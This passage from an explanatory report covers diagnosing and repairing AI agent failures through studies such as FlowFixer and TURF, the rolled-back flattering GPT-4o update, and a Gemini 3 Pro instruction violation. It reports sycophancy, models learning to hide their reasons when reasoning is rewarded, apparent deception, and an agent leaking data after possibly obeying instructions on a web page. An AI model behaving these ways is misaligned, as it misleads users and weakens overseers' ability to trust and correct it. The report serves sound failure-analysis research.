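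Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *Repair or Resample?*. They collected 536 failures from three agent systems on web tasks and drew four symptom categories from MAST: a broken constraint, repetition without progress, an unresolved error, and a mismatch between plan, action and result. When their software detects one of these symptoms, it restores the run up to that point and gives the agent advice for that symptom. For example, it shows an agent that keeps repeating itself the repeated actions and the unfinished goal, and requires it to choose an action that makes progress. The table compares this with other methods.

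| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Restart from the last step, no diagnosis | 1 | 1.3% |
| Restart from a random step, no diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun with feedback from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun after the agents look for their own mistakes | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Full rerun with no feedback | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Restart from the suspicious step, with matching advice | 1 | 20.2% |

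Asking the agents to find their own mistakes worked no better than just having them try again. The agents saw only their failed final answer, which is a poor basis for a diagnosis, but engineers who ask an agent what went wrong often give it little more. Restarting from the last step worked worst, which makes sense if the final error is usually a symptom of an earlier one.

Diagnosis helped a great deal in this test, but four out of five failures remained. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from finding the right step and how much came from the advice. The four categories describe symptoms, which Luan and colleagues say can guide a repair without identifying a unique root cause. Their result therefore supports coding what went wrong in a run more than coding why.

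FlowFixer is a test of root causes in particular. Ma and colleagues ran it on 443 failed workflows and then removed parts of it to see what each contributed:

| Version | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Complete | 71.3% |
| Without the map from causes to repair strategies | 60.2% |
| Without the list of root causes | 53.5% |
| Without either | 51.1% |
| Without the memory of earlier attempts and repairs | 41.7% |

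The list of causes added 18 percentage points to FlowFixer's repair rate, and the map from causes to strategies added 11. Without the list, FlowFixer did worse than the best competing method, which repaired 59.4% of the failures. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a good set of cause codes improves repair. The memory of earlier attempts added even more, about 30 points, so a company should also record which repairs it tried and whether they worked.

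FlowFixer also repaired some failures without diagnosing them correctly. Without the list of causes, it found the right part of the workflow in 80.2% of cases and the right cause in 54.4% of those, so both were right in about 44% of cases. Yet it repaired 53.5% of the failures. Even if every correct diagnosis led to a repair, about 10 of every 100 failures were repaired after a diagnosis that didn't match the human label, which is nearly a fifth of all its repairs.

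A success in this study means the repaired workflow ran successfully on the original test inputs, sometimes after several attempts. This is only weak evidence that the workflow would handle new inputs or that the repair broke nothing else.

### Repairs to the training data

The studies above repaired prompts, tools and individual runs. A tendency learned in training needs to be fixed at that stage, but it is hard to find which of perhaps a million training examples caused it. Murray and colleagues studied this problem in Tülu 3, a language model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, has published all its training data.

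Tülu 3 sometimes rejects true facts. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he didn't. To trace such behaviour, the researchers built a tool called TURF:

1. A language model writes short descriptions of every question and answer in the training data, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples".
2. TURF describes the faulty answer in the same way and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers.
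3. It counts which features the questions behind those answers have in common.
4. It names the commonest of these that the failing question shares as the likely trigger.

TURF linked another odd habit, writing unrequested code, to formal language in the question. The word "elucidate", for example, occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single set of programming exercises. The model had apparently learned to treat formal language as a request for code.

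TURF finds only correlations, so the researchers tested the lightning rod case by retraining the model. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. When the researchers removed such examples, or added others in which the model accepted true claims, it rejected true facts less often. It still rejected false claims more than 90% of the time, so it kept the skill that the examples were meant to teach.

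Removing the 250 examples solved only part of the problem. They belong to a set of about 11,000 that teach the model to push back against users, and removing the rest of that set lowered the rate of wrong rejections further. An engineer who recorded only the 250 examples as the cause would have been mostly right but would have missed how they interacted with the rest of the set.

The method has been shown to work only on single replies and on data from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can strengthen or weaken the same habits, but the researchers didn't fully include it in their retraining tests. Agents probably learn many of their worst habits from rewards, so how to trace those habits is still largely unsolved. Outsiders can't use TURF on most commercial models because the companies keep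 the training data private. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", said this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13, but only Anthropic could trace the cause.

*CausalFlow* (2026) connects the two kinds of repair. It changes single steps in a failed run, reruns the rest, and saves the failed and corrected versions as pairs that developers can use for training. This is an efficient way to learn from failures, but a wrong diagnosis would do more damage if a model trained on it than if one engineer acted on it once.

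### Several changes at once

A trained tendency may have more than one cause, as with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said this and other changes had probably weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also saw signs that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery worse.

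Going back to the previous version was the right first response, because it stopped the problem without anyone having to know the cause. But because it removed all the changes together, it showed only that something in the update was responsible, not which change or combination of changes. To find that out, OpenAI would have had to train versions with different subsets of the changes. Four changes give 16 possible versions, and each one is expensive to train.

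The case also needs more than one cause code. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, and it released the model even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The code "reward" would lead a company to adjust the training, while "missing check" would lead it to add a test and take its testers' doubts more seriously. Only the second repair would also help with the next unwanted behaviour, which may have nothing to do with thumbs-up ratings.

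Developers who change a model's rewards should avoid rewarding or penalising its explanations where possible. Studies have found that rewarding a model for acceptable-looking reasoning can teach it to hide its reasons while the unwanted behaviour continues.

### What a successful repair shows about the cause

A repair tests a supposed cause by changing it and showing whether the failure stops. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one tool, but broke that instruction when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception. When Singh, who investigated the case, told the model what to do if the tool didn't work, the violations stopped, which counted against deception as the explanation.

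A task that succeeds after a repair may have succeeded by chance. Huo and colleagues compare agents to flaky software tests, which can pass or fail without any change to the program. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. Of the 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. When an agent is this unstable, a success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, unless the task is also rerun without the repair for comparison.

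A correct answer can hide an unrepaired fault. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages and failed. On a full rerun they still had no records, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns and happened to be right. An engineer who checked only the answer would have marked the failure as fixed while the web tool was still broken.

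A failed repair doesn't prove the diagnosis wrong. FlowFixer correctly found that a question-answering workflow crashed because nothing checked the user's input, but its first repair added a check without connecting it properly to the next step. Once it put the check in the right place, the workflow ran. An engineer who crossed out the recorded cause after the first attempt would have discarded a correct diagnosis.

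The repairs that protect best often reveal the least about causes. If the company in the passport example takes away the agent's permission to send email, the leaks will stop whether the agent was confused, obeyed any instruction on a web page, or knew that the user would object, so the company should be no more confident in the recorded cause than before. Labelling web text as untrusted protects less but is a better test of the cause, because it should help a confused agent much more than one that knew the user would object. The company can remove the permission in the real product and test the label on a copy of the agent that still has a simulated email account.
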